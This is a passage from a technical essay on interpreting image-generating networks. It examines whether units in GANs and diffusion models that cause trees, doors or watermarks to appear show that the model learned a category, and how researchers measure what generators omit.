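The score also measures only the chosen class, so units whose removal ruined the whole picture would count as causing trees. Some current generators have such units. *Few Channels Draw The Whole Picture* (2026) ranked the channels of five recent diffusion models, including versions of FLUX and Qwen-Image, by their activation statistics. Zeroing a few top-ranked channels sharply degraded the pictures, while zeroing the same number of low-ranked ones had little effect. Removing units is therefore evidence about trees in particular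 only if the rest of the picture survives. In the church generator, the buildings remained as the trees disappeared.

### Choosing a set of units

Bau and colleagues found that objects tend to depend on more than one unit, so testing units one at a time would miss much of the effect. Testing every possible set is out of the question, because a layer of 512 units has more than $10^{35}$ sets of 20. They replace the choice between including and excluding a unit with a weight $\alpha_u$ between 0 and 1 that says how strongly to intervene on it. At the chosen locations, the partly altered pictures are

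$$x'_a=f\big((1-\alpha)\odot r\big),\qquad x'_i=f\big(\alpha\odot k+(1-\alpha)\odot r\big),$$

where $r$ holds the activations, $f$ stands for the remaining layers, and $\odot$ multiplies each unit's activations by that unit's own number. A weight of 0 leaves a unit alone. A weight of 0.5 halves its activation in the ablated picture, and moves it halfway to $k$ in the other.

Because the weights vary smoothly, the researchers can improve them in small steps by gradient descent, the method used to train the networks themselves. They look for the weights

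$$\alpha^*=\arg\min_{\alpha}\big(-\delta_{\alpha\to c}+\lambda\|\alpha\|_2\big).$$

The first term rewards a large causal effect on the class. The second is a penalty that grows with the overall size of the weights, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. Without the penalty, units that contribute almost nothing could still have large weights.

Two details keep the search practical. First, each unit's weight starts in proportion to its IoU. For trees, the best-matching unit starts at 1 and a unit with half its IoU starts at 0.5. Second, the search uses selected locations, because most of a church picture is sky, grass or trees, where a door would not appear whatever the weights. For doors, half of the selected locations contain a door, and the other half would contain one if every unit in the layer were set to $k$.

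A penalty of this kind shrinks weights but tends to leave many of them small rather than zero, so it does not by itself produce a short list of units. Bau and colleagues keep the 20 units with the largest weights, using the same number for every class and generator so that the results are comparable. There is no reason to think that each object depends on exactly 20 units.

### Which objects disappear

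In the conference room generator, the researchers found 20 units for each of five object classes and measured the effect of removing them on 1,000 random pictures. For each class, they removed the same 20 units for every picture. This erased most of the people, curtains and windows. Tables and chairs became smaller and sparser but rarely vanished.

The same object can be easy to remove in one generator and hard in another. Windows could be removed from conference rooms, but in bedrooms they were as hard to remove as conference tables. In some scenes, windows shrank or were replaced by similar-looking objects such as paintings. Bau and colleagues hypothesise that an object is hard to remove when the scene requires it, since a conference room needs chairs and building codes require a window in a bedroom.

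Another possible explanation is that the generator spreads tables over more than 20 units, so the remaining units still produce smaller tables after 20 are removed. This is plausible because the dining room generator has 31 units for tables and their parts in a single layer. To tell the explanations apart, one could remove more units and see whether the tables eventually disappear while the room stays intact.

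### Where doors can appear

To insert doors, Bau and colleagues activated 20 door units in the fourth layer of the church generator at one grid cell at a time. Doors appeared on buildings, especially where there was already a window or brickwork. The same intervention produced no door in the sky or on a tree.

The same intervention produced doors that differed in size, orientation, material and style to suit the building. On the project's website, Bau and colleagues describe a heavy door facing left in a big stone wall and a small curtain door facing right in a little hut. The units therefore control whether there is a door, while other activations determine much of its appearance. Some of the added door pixels come from enlarging an existing door.

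To find where doors that failed to appear were suppressed, Bau and colleagues traced the change through the later layers, measuring how much each channel changed relative to its usual activity. The small change in the fourth layer grew through the network and peaked at layer 12. Its effect on layer 14 was larger near buildings than near trees or sky. So the later layers suppress the door where it does not belong, but Bau and colleagues leave open how they do so.

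### Units that spoil pictures

The same approach can also find units that produce artefacts, the distorted or unnatural patches that sometimes appear in a GAN's pictures. Bau and colleagues looked at the ten pictures that most activated each of 512 units and flagged 20 units whose pictures had visible artefacts, which took about ten minutes. They then ablated those 20 units.

They measured the improvement with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares a set of generated pictures with a set of real ones. An image-recognition network called Inception turns each picture into a list of 2,048 numbers. For each set, one computes the average list $\mu$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how the numbers vary together. The distance is then

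$$\text{FID}=\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2+\operatorname{Tr}\!\big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big),$$

where $\operatorname{Tr}$ adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. Lower is better, and two sets with the same averages and covariances score 0. That does not make them alike in every way, since, as *MIND* (2026) points out, very different distributions can share both.

Ablating the 20 artefact units lowered the FID from 43.16 to 27.14. Ablating 20 random units left it at 43.17, so the gain depends on which units are removed. *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (2026) warns that FID can differ from human judgement, but here people also preferred the repaired picture to the original in 72.4% of comparisons, against 49.9% for random ablation. A 2019 summary by Bau and colleagues gives different figures but a similar fall, from 52.87 to 32.11.

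The drop was measured on 10,000 generated pictures in which the artefact units were highly active. These pictures could improve the most, so the drop is not an estimate for the generator's ordinary output.

The researchers also tried to find artefact units automatically. For each unit, they took the 10,000 pictures out of 200,000 that activated it most and computed the FID of that group. Of the 20 units with the worst scores, 10 were among the 20 that people had flagged.

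In *Automatic Correction of Internal Units in Generative Neural Networks*, Tousi, Jeong and colleagues (2021) examined why a short list of bad units is not enough. In a church generator, the unit with the fifth-worst FID out of 512 was active in natural-looking pictures. Several units often shared one type of artefact, and the top 20 could miss some of those units. In one picture, ablating the 20 automatically chosen units left a texture error in place, but ablating 15 units selected by hand for that error removed it. Simply ablating more units also damaged the trees and the building.

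One method for correcting defects in generated images trains a classifier to locate the defective region and ranks units by how much they overlap it (IoU). It then reduces the activation of the highest-ranked units in several early layers. This gave better FID scores on churches, bedrooms and faces than the original approach, which sets units to zero in one layer.

### What the 2020 study added

*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020), a later paper by the same group, covers both classifiers and generators and simplifies the method. A unit counts as on wherever its activation is in its own top 1%, whatever the class. To choose units for an intervention, the researchers take the 20 with the highest IoU instead of optimising weights. They also stress that a lamp unit in a classifier responds to a lamp already in the picture, while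 one in a generator is active before the picture exists, as part of the computation that draws the lamp.

Ablating 20 tree units in the church generator cut the number of tree pixels by 53.3% over 10,000 pictures. Similar ablations had a more complete effect in the classifier. Without the 20 units most important for ski resorts, its accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 53.5%, where guessing gives 50%. The comparison is rough, because the classifier's units were chosen for their effect on accuracy and the generator's for their overlap with trees.

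When trees were removed from a generated picture of a church, the generator filled the space with walls and windows, a part of the building the original picture did not show. Bau and colleagues take this as a sign that the generator computes more of the scene than it displays.

The study also tested doors more widely, forcing the door units on at every grid location in 10,000 pictures, and the earlier pattern held.

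The clearest evidence that a single unit can represent an object incompletely comes from a generator of kitchen images. Bau and colleagues used a unit that matched parts of windows to predict whether an image would contain a large window, defined as one covering more than 5% of the image. On 800 images with such windows and 800 without, a cut-off on the unit's peak activation was right 78.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

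In many of the errors, the picture had large windows but the unit was not active at all. Bau and colleagues infer from this that other units could also produce windows.

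## Does a unit that causes an object show that the category was learned?

On the website for *GAN Dissection*, Bau and colleagues say a computer could draw a scene either by composing it from objects it knows or by memorising an image and replaying one like it. They claim their results are evidence that the networks "have learned some aspects of composition".

The experiments support the claim that a unit can cause trees to appear in an image. This is weaker than the claim that the generator has learned the category "tree", because the trees that the unit adds or removes may be copies of trees in the training images.

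### The case for a learned category

A single set of units can control objects that look very different. One dining room unit matches image regions containing tables, and Bau and colleagues write that "the only obvious commonality among these regions is the concept of a table". The same 20 door units produce different doors to suit different walls, and they produce no door in the sky. If a generator stored each training photograph as a separate whole picture, we would not expect all the doors to depend on the same 20 units, or an inserted door to suit its wall.

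The walls that Bau and colleagues found behind removed trees also count against replay, because a replayed photograph has nothing behind its trees.

Bau's doctoral thesis, *Dissection of Deep Neural Networks* (2021), compares ablation with a story by the neuroscientist Jerome Lettvin, in which a patient loses all the neurons for his mother and can no longer describe her, but can still talk about the red dress she wore. Ablating a generator's tree units similarly removes trees but not buildings. Bau regards the equivalent evidence from image classifiers as circumstantial, because a classifier, unlike a generator, does not produce a picture that shows what is missing once a unit is removed.

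The thesis also tests whether units match concepts by chance. In one layer of an image classifier, the units matched 72 visual concepts. Bau then mixed the units at random into new combinations that carried the same information, and these matched only 18. An arbitrary combination of activations therefore would not necessarily match a concept.

When Bau asks whether a GAN "knows about" a tree, he means whether it models trees as a class of object distinct from buildings and roads, with its own appearance and usual surroundings. Units that cause trees to appear are good evidence that a generator handles trees separately from buildings, but it could do so even if it copied every tree from its training images.

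### What the studies compared with training photographs

*GAN Dissection* uses the Fréchet Inception Distance to compare generated pictures with 50,000 real photographs. This measure cannot detect copying, since a generator that reproduced a random sample of its training photographs would get an excellent score. Bau's thesis also pairs real photographs with the most similar pictures a generator can make, but it does this to find objects that the generator leaves out.

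None of these comparisons shows whether a particular tree is a copy. One could search for copies, because the 1.26 million church photographs and the trained generators are public.

### A generator that only stores trees

Suppose someone builds a generator by hand from 1,000 church photographs. For each photograph $i$, the generator stores a background layer $B_i$, with walls painted in where the trees stood, and a tree layer $T_i$, with the trees cut out of the photograph. A mask $M_i$ is 1 at the pixels those trees cover and 0 elsewhere.

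The random vector picks one of the 1,000 scenes and also decides, with even odds, whether to show its trees. A single unit acts as the switch. Its activation $g$ equals $M_i$ when the trees should appear and 0 when they should not. The picture at pixel $p$ is then

$$x(p)=g(p)M_i(p)\,T_i(p)+\big(1-g(p)M_i(p)\big)B_i(p).$$

Suppose the stored trees cover 20% of the pixels on average. They appear half the time, so trees cover 10% of the pixels in ordinary pictures. This generator passes the tests for a tree unit:

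- The unit is on exactly where a tree is visible, so with a perfect segmentation network its IoU is 1. The best tree unit in the real church generator scored 0.32.
- Forcing the unit off removes every tree. In the real generator, ablating 20 units removed about half the tree pixels.
- Forcing it on everywhere raises the share of tree pixels to 20%, so the normalised average causal effect is (0.20 − 0)/0.10 = 2.

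Yet this generator can produce at most 2,000 pictures, and every tree in them comes from a training photograph.

It also reproduces much of the evidence for a learned category. The stored trees differ in colour, shape and viewpoint, so their only obvious common feature is that they are trees. Switching them off would reveal walls. If the layers held doors instead, each door would suit its wall because it came from that wall, and none would appear in the sky because no photograph had one there.

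The walls do require information that isn't in the original photograph, because the trees hide them. In the hand-built generator, a person painted the walls in. A trained generator that fills in plausible walls has probably learned something about walls, but this is little evidence about how it draws trees.

Training might produce something like this store when the data contain many versions of one scene with a single part changed, like the shop photographs of one room with different carpets. There is no particular reason to think this happened in the church generator, which probably does draw new trees. But finding a causal unit in the generator cannot establish that it draws new trees, because the store also has a causal unit.

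### How much a causal unit should change the odds

Bayes' rule gives a way to measure the strength of this evidence. For two hypotheses $A$ and $B$ and a finding $E$,

$$\frac{P(A\mid E)}{P(B\mid E)}=\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}\times\frac{P(E\mid A)}{P(E\mid B)}.$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the finding is under $A$ than under $B$. In the following example, the finding is a unit that causes trees to appear in generated images, and the numbers are invented.

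| Hypothesis | Probability before | Chance of the finding | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The generator learned the category | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| It stores trees behind a shared switch | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| It stores whole photographs separately | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The chance under the first hypothesis is only 0.60 because a generator could learn trees but spread them over many units.

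The finding raises the probability of a learned category from 0.50 to 0.75, but only because it makes separately stored photographs less likely. The finding has a probability of 0.60 under a learned category and 0.80 under a shared switch. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.60/0.80, or 0.75, which slightly favours the switch.

Someone who finds the shared switch implausible might give it a prior probability of 0.01 and move the rest to separately stored photographs. The same finding would then raise the probability of a learned category to 0.90. So the strength of the inference depends heavily on how plausible the shared switch seemed beforehand, which experiments on the unit do little to settle.

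### Results that the store could not match

The store can show a tree only where the original photograph had one, so it cannot put one scene's tree beside another scene's church.

The door experiments come close to this kind of test. Doors were easiest to add where the picture already had a window. A photograph with a window in some spot does not also have a door there, so a store of doors cut from the same photographs would rarely produce this result.

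A more elaborate store could put doors in new settings by pasting them from a library of doors cut from photographs, using a rule for which walls each door suits. Every door would still be a copy. To rule this out, researchers could crop the inserted doors and compare them with doors in the training photographs.

The pairing of object and setting also has to be absent from training. Doors in brick walls are common, so adding one shows little. A better experiment would deliberately leave out a pairing, as Okawa and colleagues did. For example, researchers could remove every photograph with a tree beside a dome, train a generator on the rest, and then force its tree units on beside domes.

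Suppose trees appear. If the chance of this was 0.5 given that the generator learned the category, and 0.01 under either of the two storage hypotheses in the table, the probability that it learned the category rises from 0.75 to 0.99. If the training set might still contain some photographs with the pairing, the chance under the storage hypotheses could be 0.3, and the probability would rise only to 0.83.

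### Units for a watermark

Some units in a real generator control something close to copied material. In *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020) studied a later GAN, StyleGANv2, trained on the church photographs. Some of its pictures have text across the middle or along the bottom that resembles the stock-photo watermarks in the training set.

The researchers marked the text in ten pictures and found the units most correlated with it. In 1,000 unaltered pictures, they counted 64 watermarks in the middle and 26 at the bottom. Zeroing 30 units reduced these to 0 and 6. Zeroing 60 units left 4 at the bottom but began to change the rest of the picture.

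These units pass the same causal test for watermarks that tree units pass for trees, but they probably control a fairly fixed pattern from the training photographs. It is unclear how closely the generated text matches any particular watermark. Even so, the example shows that ablation cannot distinguish a unit for a varied category from a unit for a repeated pattern. A single unit may also have both roles, since researchers have linked one neuron in Stable Diffusion both to people and to memorised images.

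### Concept neurons for a single subject

A causal set can also correspond to one individual rather than a category. In *Cones*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2023) searched Stable Diffusion v1.4 for "concept neurons" that produce a particular subject, such as one cat or one wooden pot. They usually started with three to five photographs of the subject. Each of their "neurons" is a single weight in the attention layers, so unlike the units discussed so far, it has no activation that could track the cat across pictures.

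Their search uses a loss $\mathcal{L}$ with two parts. One is low when the model can denoise the supplied photographs from a prompt that gives the subject a made-up name. The other is low when the model still handles other members of the category, such as other cats. Shrinking a weight from $\theta$ to $\alpha\theta$, with $\alpha$ just below 1, changes the loss by approximately

$$-(1-\alpha)\,\theta\,\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial\theta}.$$

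If $\theta\,\partial\mathcal{L}/\partial\theta$ is positive, shrinking the weight lowers the loss, and the weight counts as a concept neuron.

Liu and colleagues give each weight a multiplier that starts at 1 and adjust the multipliers over 1,000 steps to reduce the loss. They then set to zero every weight whose multiplier has fallen below a threshold. For one subject, these were about 1.3% of the attention weights. The altered model draws the subject in whatever scene the prompt describes, so setting weights to zero makes the subject appear, the reverse of what ablation does in the church generator.

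The sets of weights for different subjects are largely separate. In one layer, the sets for a cat and a wooden pot shared only 2.42% of their weights, and zeroing both sets let the model draw the cat and the pot together.

Finding these weights does not show that Stable Diffusion learned this particular cat during training. The search used photographs of the cat to choose the weights, and the lists it produces average 1.43 megabytes, enough to describe several photographs. The search may therefore have added the cat to the model rather than found it there. Repeating the search with an object made after the model was trained would help test this. If it worked equally well, finding such a set of weights would not be evidence that the model had learned the subject in training.

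What the model learned about cats in general presumably helps it draw the subject in new poses and places. But zeroing these weights makes the model draw one particular cat, so the weights do not represent the category "cat".

This objection is much weaker against the door units. Choosing 20 units out of 512 takes about 118 bits, or 15 bytes. With the 20 activation values that the researchers impose, the intervention takes about 100 bytes. That is too little to describe a detailed door, let alone a different one for each wall, so the doors' appearance must come from the generator.

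### Rewriting a generator's associations

*Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* gives better evidence that many pictures share a rule. Bau and colleagues changed the weights of one layer rather than activations, treating the layer as a lookup table. A key $k$ is the list of activations at one location, such as the top of a tower. The weights $W$ turn the key into a value $v=Wk$, a small pattern of activations that later layers turn into part of the picture, such as a pointed roof.

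If the keys have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, the weights

$$W=\sum_i v_i k_i^{\top}$$

return the right value for every key, because multiplying by $k_j$ cancels every term except $v_j$. For example, let $k_1=(1,0)$ stand for tower tops, with the value "spire", and $k_2=(0,1)$ for treetops, with the value "foliage". Adding $(v_2-v_1)k_1^{\top}$ to $W$ makes tower tops return foliage and does not affect treetops.

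Keys in a real network overlap, so changing one association can disturb others. Bau and colleagues look for the weights that fit the old pairs as well as possible while returning the new value $v_*$ for the key $k_*$. The solution is

$$W_1=W_0+\Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top},\qquad C=KK^{\top},$$

where the columns of $K$ are the old keys and the vector $\Lambda$ depends on the new value. The edit is a single column multiplied by a single row, which makes it a very restricted change to the layer. Real layers also contain nonlinear steps, so in practice the researchers fix the row and find $\Lambda$ by optimisation.

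To make an edit, a user copies an object from one generated picture, pastes it into another, and marks a few similar places where the change should also apply. Bau and colleagues used this method to replace domes in the StyleGANv2 church generator and measured the result over 10,000 pictures. The edit changed 92% of dome pixels to the new category when the replacement was a spire, and 49% when it was a tree. Fine-tuning all the generator's weights instead changed 41% for spires and 10% for trees, and disturbed the rest of the picture far more.

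If the generator stored each dome separately, one small edit should not affect most of them. The spire result is therefore good evidence that domes in many pictures depend on a shared association. The tree result is weaker evidence, because about half the dome pixels did not become tree.

Another edit changed a relationship between distant objects. In a generator of kitchens, adding windows to a wall normally makes reflections appear on shiny tables. The researchers used 15 pairs of scenes to find a single direction of change in one layer that reversed this effect, so adding windows dimmed the reflections. If the generator had only stored unrelated kitchen pictures, it would not have a single rule that could be reversed.

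Bau's thesis describes such layers as having "memorised" rules. Memorising in this sense is compatible with learning a category, because one stored rule can apply to many new pictures. *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules* (2021) applied the method to image classifiers, and *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) still takes the same view of a layer. In one example, the edit links wooden wheels to a classifier's activations for cars, so the classifier recognises cars with wooden wheels.

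The trees that replace domes also appear in a setting that was probably absent from training. Bau and colleagues describe these pictures as "unlike any seen in a training set". Their description appears to rest on common sense rather than a search, but trees growing out of church towers must be rare in photographs. The simple store of trees could not produce these pictures.

Even so, the researchers supplied the link between towers and trees, and the original generator did not draw such pictures. The edit shows that the later layers can draw foliage in a new place, but the foliage itself may not be new, because a generator could reuse the texture of a stored tree.

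### The segmentation network's categories

The segmentation network assigns the label "tree" in these results. If it also labelled hedges and ivy as trees, a unit for leafy texture in general could be mistaken for a tree unit.

A unit can also seem broader than it is because researchers measure it only on the generator's own pictures. Suppose the only trees a generator draws are conifers. A unit that controls those conifers would score just as well as one that controlled every kind of tree, because the pictures contain no oaks or palms to tell the two apart. Measuring how varied the unit's trees are would help show how broad the unit is, and comparing them with the training photographs would show how many are new.

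A segmentation network trained on ordinary photographs may also mislabel objects in unusual settings, such as a tree on top of a tower, and these settings matter most for testing whether the generator learned a category. The 49% figure for domes replaced by trees could be too low if the network missed some trees, or too high if it labelled vaguely green towers as trees. Human raters could check a sample of the images.

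### What a causal unit establishes

In the church generator, zeroing 20 particular units removes, on average, about half of the pixels that the segmentation network labels as tree, while buildings remain. Many of the generator's trees, whether copied or new, therefore probably depend on a shared set of units that its buildings largely do not depend on.

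## Does a missing unit show that a category was not learned?

Suppose Bau and colleagues had found no tree unit in the church generator. If the generator's pictures still contained trees, its activations must have carried that information in some other form. If the pictures contained no trees, the search could not have found a tree unit, because the search compares units with objects in the generator's own pictures.

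A failed search is therefore weak evidence at best that a category was not learned. In the previous section's invented example, a generator that had learned trees had a 60% chance of having a causal unit, so the search would fail on 40% of such generators. Even if the search always failed on generators that had not learned trees, a failure would only lower the probability that a generator had learned them from 50% to 29%.

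### A tree that two units share

One reason a search can fail is that the generator spreads a concept over several units. Take an imaginary layer with two units, whose activations at each place depend on whether there is a tree ($t=1$ or $0$) and on how bright the place is ($b$, a whole number from 0 to 9):

$$r_1=b+t,\qquad r_2=9-b+t.$$

| Place | $t$ | $b$ | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
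| Sunlit wall | 0 | 8 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| Sunlit tree | 1 | 7 | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| Shaded wall | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Shaded tree | 1 | 2 | 3 | 8 | 11 |

Unit 1 is equally active at the sunlit wall and the sunlit tree. Unit 2 is more active at the shaded wall than at the sunlit tree, so no threshold on its activation separates trees from walls. But the sum of the two activations is always 11 where there is a tree and 9 where there isn't. On a plot of $r_1$ against $r_2$, adding a tree moves the point along one diagonal, and changing the brightness moves it along the other.

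The dissection method would miss this. Suppose trees cover 200 of 1,000 pixels, and every brightness level is equally common among trees and elsewhere. For trees, the method would choose a threshold that only the brightest trees exceed, so unit 1 would be on at 20 tree pixels, for an IoU of 0.10. For places with a brightness of 5 or more, unit 1 can reach an IoU of 0.96. The method would therefore label unit 1 "bright" and unit 2 "dark", and would report no tree unit. Ablation would not help much either, because zeroing one of the units also changes the brightness. Removing a tree without changing the brightness would require lowering both units by 1.

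In his thesis, Bau tested a real version of this example by randomly rotating a classifier layer of 256 units, so that each new unit was a weighted mixture of all the old ones. The rest of the network can be adjusted to undo the rotation, so the classifier gives exactly the same answers. But the number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%. Smaller rotations caused smaller losses.

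Someone who looked for units that match concepts would conclude that the rotated network had lost most of its concepts, although it could do everything it did before. Ordinary training probably doesn't leave concepts this hard to find, since the units matched many more concepts before the rotation.

### Missing labels and the wrong layer

A search can also fail because there is no label for what a unit tracks, as happened with the living room generator's unit for white letterbox stripes. The problem is worse for simpler patterns. In the first layer of one classifier, Bau found 57 units that people could interpret, but raters accepted the automatic labels for only 37% of them. In the fifth layer, they accepted 71%. Bau attributes this to the labelled dataset, which has too few colours and textures to describe most units in the first layer. The same limit applies to fine distinctions between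 objects. If the only label is "tree", the method cannot identify separate units for pines and palms.

A third way to miss a unit is to search the wrong layer. In the classifiers that Bau studied, units for objects are most common in the last convolutional layer, while in the living room generator they are most common in the middle. A researcher used to classifiers might look near the end of the generator and wrongly conclude that it had no units for sofas.

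### Counting what a GAN leaves out

A search for units cannot show that something is missing, so researchers have compared a generator's pictures with real ones. In *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) ran a segmentation network on 10,000 generated pictures and 10,000 real photographs, and compared how many pixels each of 336 object classes covered in the two sets.

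The Fréchet Segmentation Distance (FSD) summarises the differences. It has the same formula as the Fréchet Inception Distance, but the averages and covariances describe the pixel counts of the object classes instead of the outputs of an image-recognition network. Two samples of real bedroom photographs had a distance of 5.57, which shows how much difference to expect from chance. The table gives the distances for three bedroom generators, from the oldest design to the newest.

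| Generator | FSD | Some objects it draws too little |
|---|---|---|
| WGAN-GP | 428.4 | beds, curtains, cushions |
| Progressive GAN | 85.2 | people, cushions, carpets, lamps |
| StyleGAN | 22.6 | doors, wardrobes, people |

The Progressive GAN trained on churches, the same type of generator as in the tree experiments, drew too few people, cars and fences. A kitchen generator drew too few chairs and stove exhausts, and a living room generator left out coffee tables and ottomans. Rarity in the training data does not fully explain these omissions. Bau and colleagues point out that people are more common than fountains in the church photographs, and they leave open why the generator draws too few people.

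These counts do not show why an object is missing. The generator might be unable to draw people, or it might be able to draw them but rarely do so. It might also draw people so badly that the segmentation network does not recognise them.

### Asking a generator to redraw a photograph

To distinguish these cases, the 2019 study took real photographs that contained people or other neglected objects and looked for the closest pictures the generator could make. Searching directly for a random vector $z$ that reproduces the photograph did not work on a Progressive GAN with 15 layers, even for pictures that the generator had made itself.

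Bau and colleagues therefore searched for activations in an early layer instead. If $G_f$ stands for the layers after that point and $x$ is the photograph, they look for

$$r^*=\arg\min_r \ell\big(G_f(r),x\big),$$

where $\ell$ measures the difference between two pictures, both in their pixels and in the features that an image-recognition network extracts from them. This is an easier task, because the search can use activations that no random vector would produce. Every picture the whole generator can make is also one that $G_f$ can make. So if $G_f$ cannot draw a person, neither can the generator.

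The search starts with a second network, trained to run the generator backwards, which estimates the random vector that would produce the photograph. The search then adjusts the activations of each early layer, with a penalty on large changes, until the picture is as close to the photograph as it can get. This method recovered pictures made by the generator itself with over 99% accuracy. Bau and colleagues conclude that when it fails on a photograph, the cause is probably the generator, not the search.

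When the generator reconstructed photographs of churches, it left out the large human figures and the parallel lines of a fence. It drew the scenes as though these objects had never been there, rather than blurring or deforming them. When a bedroom generator reconstructed a dining room, it turned a table with a white tablecloth into something like a bed with a white sheet.

This is much better evidence of an omission than a missing unit is, because it does not depend on how the generator might store people. But the search does not fully support the argument about $G_f$. The penalty keeps the search close to activations that the early layers already produce, so it could miss more distant ones that would produce a person. The 99% accuracy was also measured on pictures that the generator can certainly make, and the network that supplies the first guess learned only from such pictures, so it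 may give a poor starting point for a photograph with a person in it.

The method can also only give evidence that the generator cannot make a picture. A successful reconstruction does not show that the generator can make it, because the activations that produced the reconstruction may never arise from a random vector.

Even strong evidence that a generator omits a category applies only to that generator. The conference room generator in the earlier experiments was also a Progressive GAN, and it had units for people's heads and bodies. The church generator's difficulty generating people must therefore come from its training photographs or its training, not from its design alone.

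### Comparing thousands of concepts

A list of 336 object classes leaves out most of what a picture can contain. In *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025) instead used 32,000 concepts that a network had learned without human labels. They tested the diffusion models Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion 2.1, PixArt and Kandinsky. They took 10,000 captioned images from LAION-5B, a collection of web images used to train such models, and had each model generate a picture from every caption.

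The 32,000 concepts come from a sparse autoencoder, which re-expresses a network's activations through a large learned dictionary. Here the network is DINOv2, a vision network separate from the four image generators that turns finished pictures into lists of features. The dictionary was trained on its features for about 1.28 million photographs. Bohacek and colleagues treat the generators as black boxes, so their results describe the generators' outputs and are not direct evidence about the units inside them.

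For each concept $k$, they compare its average activation $\xi_k$ on the generated pictures $x'$ with its average on the real images $x$:

$$\delta(k)=\sigma\big(\mathbb{E}[\xi_k(x')]-\mathbb{E}[\xi_k(x)]\big),\qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

A score of 0.5 means the concept is equally active in both sets. A concept counts as suppressed if its score is below 0.1 and exaggerated if its score is above 0.9.

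All four models suppressed some concepts and exaggerated others, but the scores had a longer tail on the suppressed side. Their skewness, which is negative when the lower tail is longer, ranged from −0.23 for Kandinsky to −0.54 for Stable Diffusion 2.1. The suppressed concepts included bird feeders, DVDs and the white space on documents, and the exaggerated ones included wooden backgrounds, palm trees and dark shadows under animals.

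All the models omitted some of the same concepts, such as the white space on documents. Other omissions were specific to one model, such as cooking pans, which only Kandinsky failed to draw. The scores of the two Stable Diffusion models correlated at 0.82, but those of Stable Diffusion 1.5 correlated at only 0.41 with PixArt's and 0.46 with Kandinsky's. Concepts that were rare in the real images tended to show larger differences, which suggests that scarce training data causes many of the omissions.

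A low score can have other causes. The measure averages how strongly a concept is active, so a concept that appears just as often but less prominently can also score low. A caption may also not mention something visible in its image, in which case nothing in the caption prompts the model to draw it. Like the segmentation network, the dictionary limits the comparison to the concepts it contains.

A score near 0.5 can also be misleading, because a model that copied its training images would have no blindspots by this measure. When Bohacek and colleagues looked at the individual pictures that differed least from their real counterparts, they found what appeared to be copies of memorised templates.

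To rule out poor captions as the explanation, they prompted the models directly for two of the suppressed concepts. ChatGPT wrote 50 prompts for each concept, and the models generated five pictures from each prompt. Stable Diffusion 1.5 succeeded in drawing bird feeders, but Kandinsky generally failed to draw a whole one, though it sometimes drew a holder or a string. For glossy DVD discs, Kandinsky succeeded and Stable Diffusion 1.5 failed.

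### When the prompt is the problem

A model that fails to draw a bird feeder in 250 pictures might still be able to draw one. *Generating images of rare concepts using pre-trained diffusion models* (2023) found that diffusion models often fail on concepts with several thousand training images, but can draw them if the starting noise is carefully chosen. Choosing the noise requires a few reference images of the concept. The noise consists of thousands of numbers, so some of the information about the object could come from the reference images rather than the model.

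Other methods change the prompt or the way the model uses it. According to *ADAPT* (2026), the earlier method R2F improves pictures of rare combinations without further training by alternating the prompt with a more common one that a language model suggests. *Rare Concept Generation via Counterfactual Inference in Diffusion Models* (Jiang, 2026) attributes failures on rare combinations to the strong association between objects and their usual attributes, and reports better results from a method that blocks this association. If a model can draw something after such a change, its earlier failure was not due to a lack of ability.

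The clearest evidence that an ability can exist before prompts reveal it comes from small models. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained diffusion models on pictures of large red, large blue and small red circles, then asked for small blue ones. As in the earlier experiments by Okawa and colleagues, the models received a short code instead of a text prompt, and trained classifiers checked the results.

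At many points during training, they tried to get a small blue circle in three ways:

- With a plain prompt, some of the five training runs succeeded almost every time after about 8,000 training steps, and the others never did.
- With an intervention on the model's activations, which added or subtracted the component for a concept such as "blue", all five runs succeeded from about 6,000 steps.
- With an exaggerated prompt, which asked for a stronger blue than any in the training data, all five runs again succeeded from about 6,000 steps.

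The intervention itself probably did not supply the blue circle, because the same intervention did not work before about 6,000 steps. Something in the model had to change first, and it changed at about the same point in every run.

Park and colleagues also took the part of a finished model that processes the prompt and put it into earlier versions of the same model. With this part, versions from about the time the interventions began to work, and later ones, could draw small blue circles from a plain prompt. So the model seems to learn how to vary colour and size separately before it learns to connect the prompt to that ability.

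In some cases a model does not reach the second stage during training. A model trained on photographs of celebrities had not learned to draw women with hats from a plain prompt after 2 million training steps, although interventions on its activations began to produce such images after about 500,000. Judging the model only by its ordinary outputs would have given the wrong impression of what it could do.

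Vague captions can also hide an ability. In another experiment, Park and colleagues removed the word "red" from half of the prompts for red triangles, then asked the models for a blue triangle. The models succeeded after about 1,000 training steps when the prompt was exaggerated, but with a plain prompt, three of the five runs still failed after 2,000 steps. The researchers compare this to strawberries, which captions rarely describe as red. One large image model they tried drew a red strawberry when asked for a yellow one.

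These experiments concern new combinations of attributes the models had already seen, so they do not show that a model can have a hidden ability to draw an object that is entirely missing from its outputs. Most of them also use very simple pictures, and Park and colleagues say further work is needed to find out how far the results apply to real data.

### What would support "has not learned"

A claim that a generator has not learned a category has to be narrow enough to test. A few tiny figures in the distance could make "the church generator has not learned people" false, but the 2019 experiments do address the narrower claim that it has not learned to draw large human figures. The generator draws too few people, and it leaves out large figures even when the search can adjust the activations to match a photograph. This is probably the best-supported omission described here, although a wider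 search of the activations might still find a way to draw large figures.

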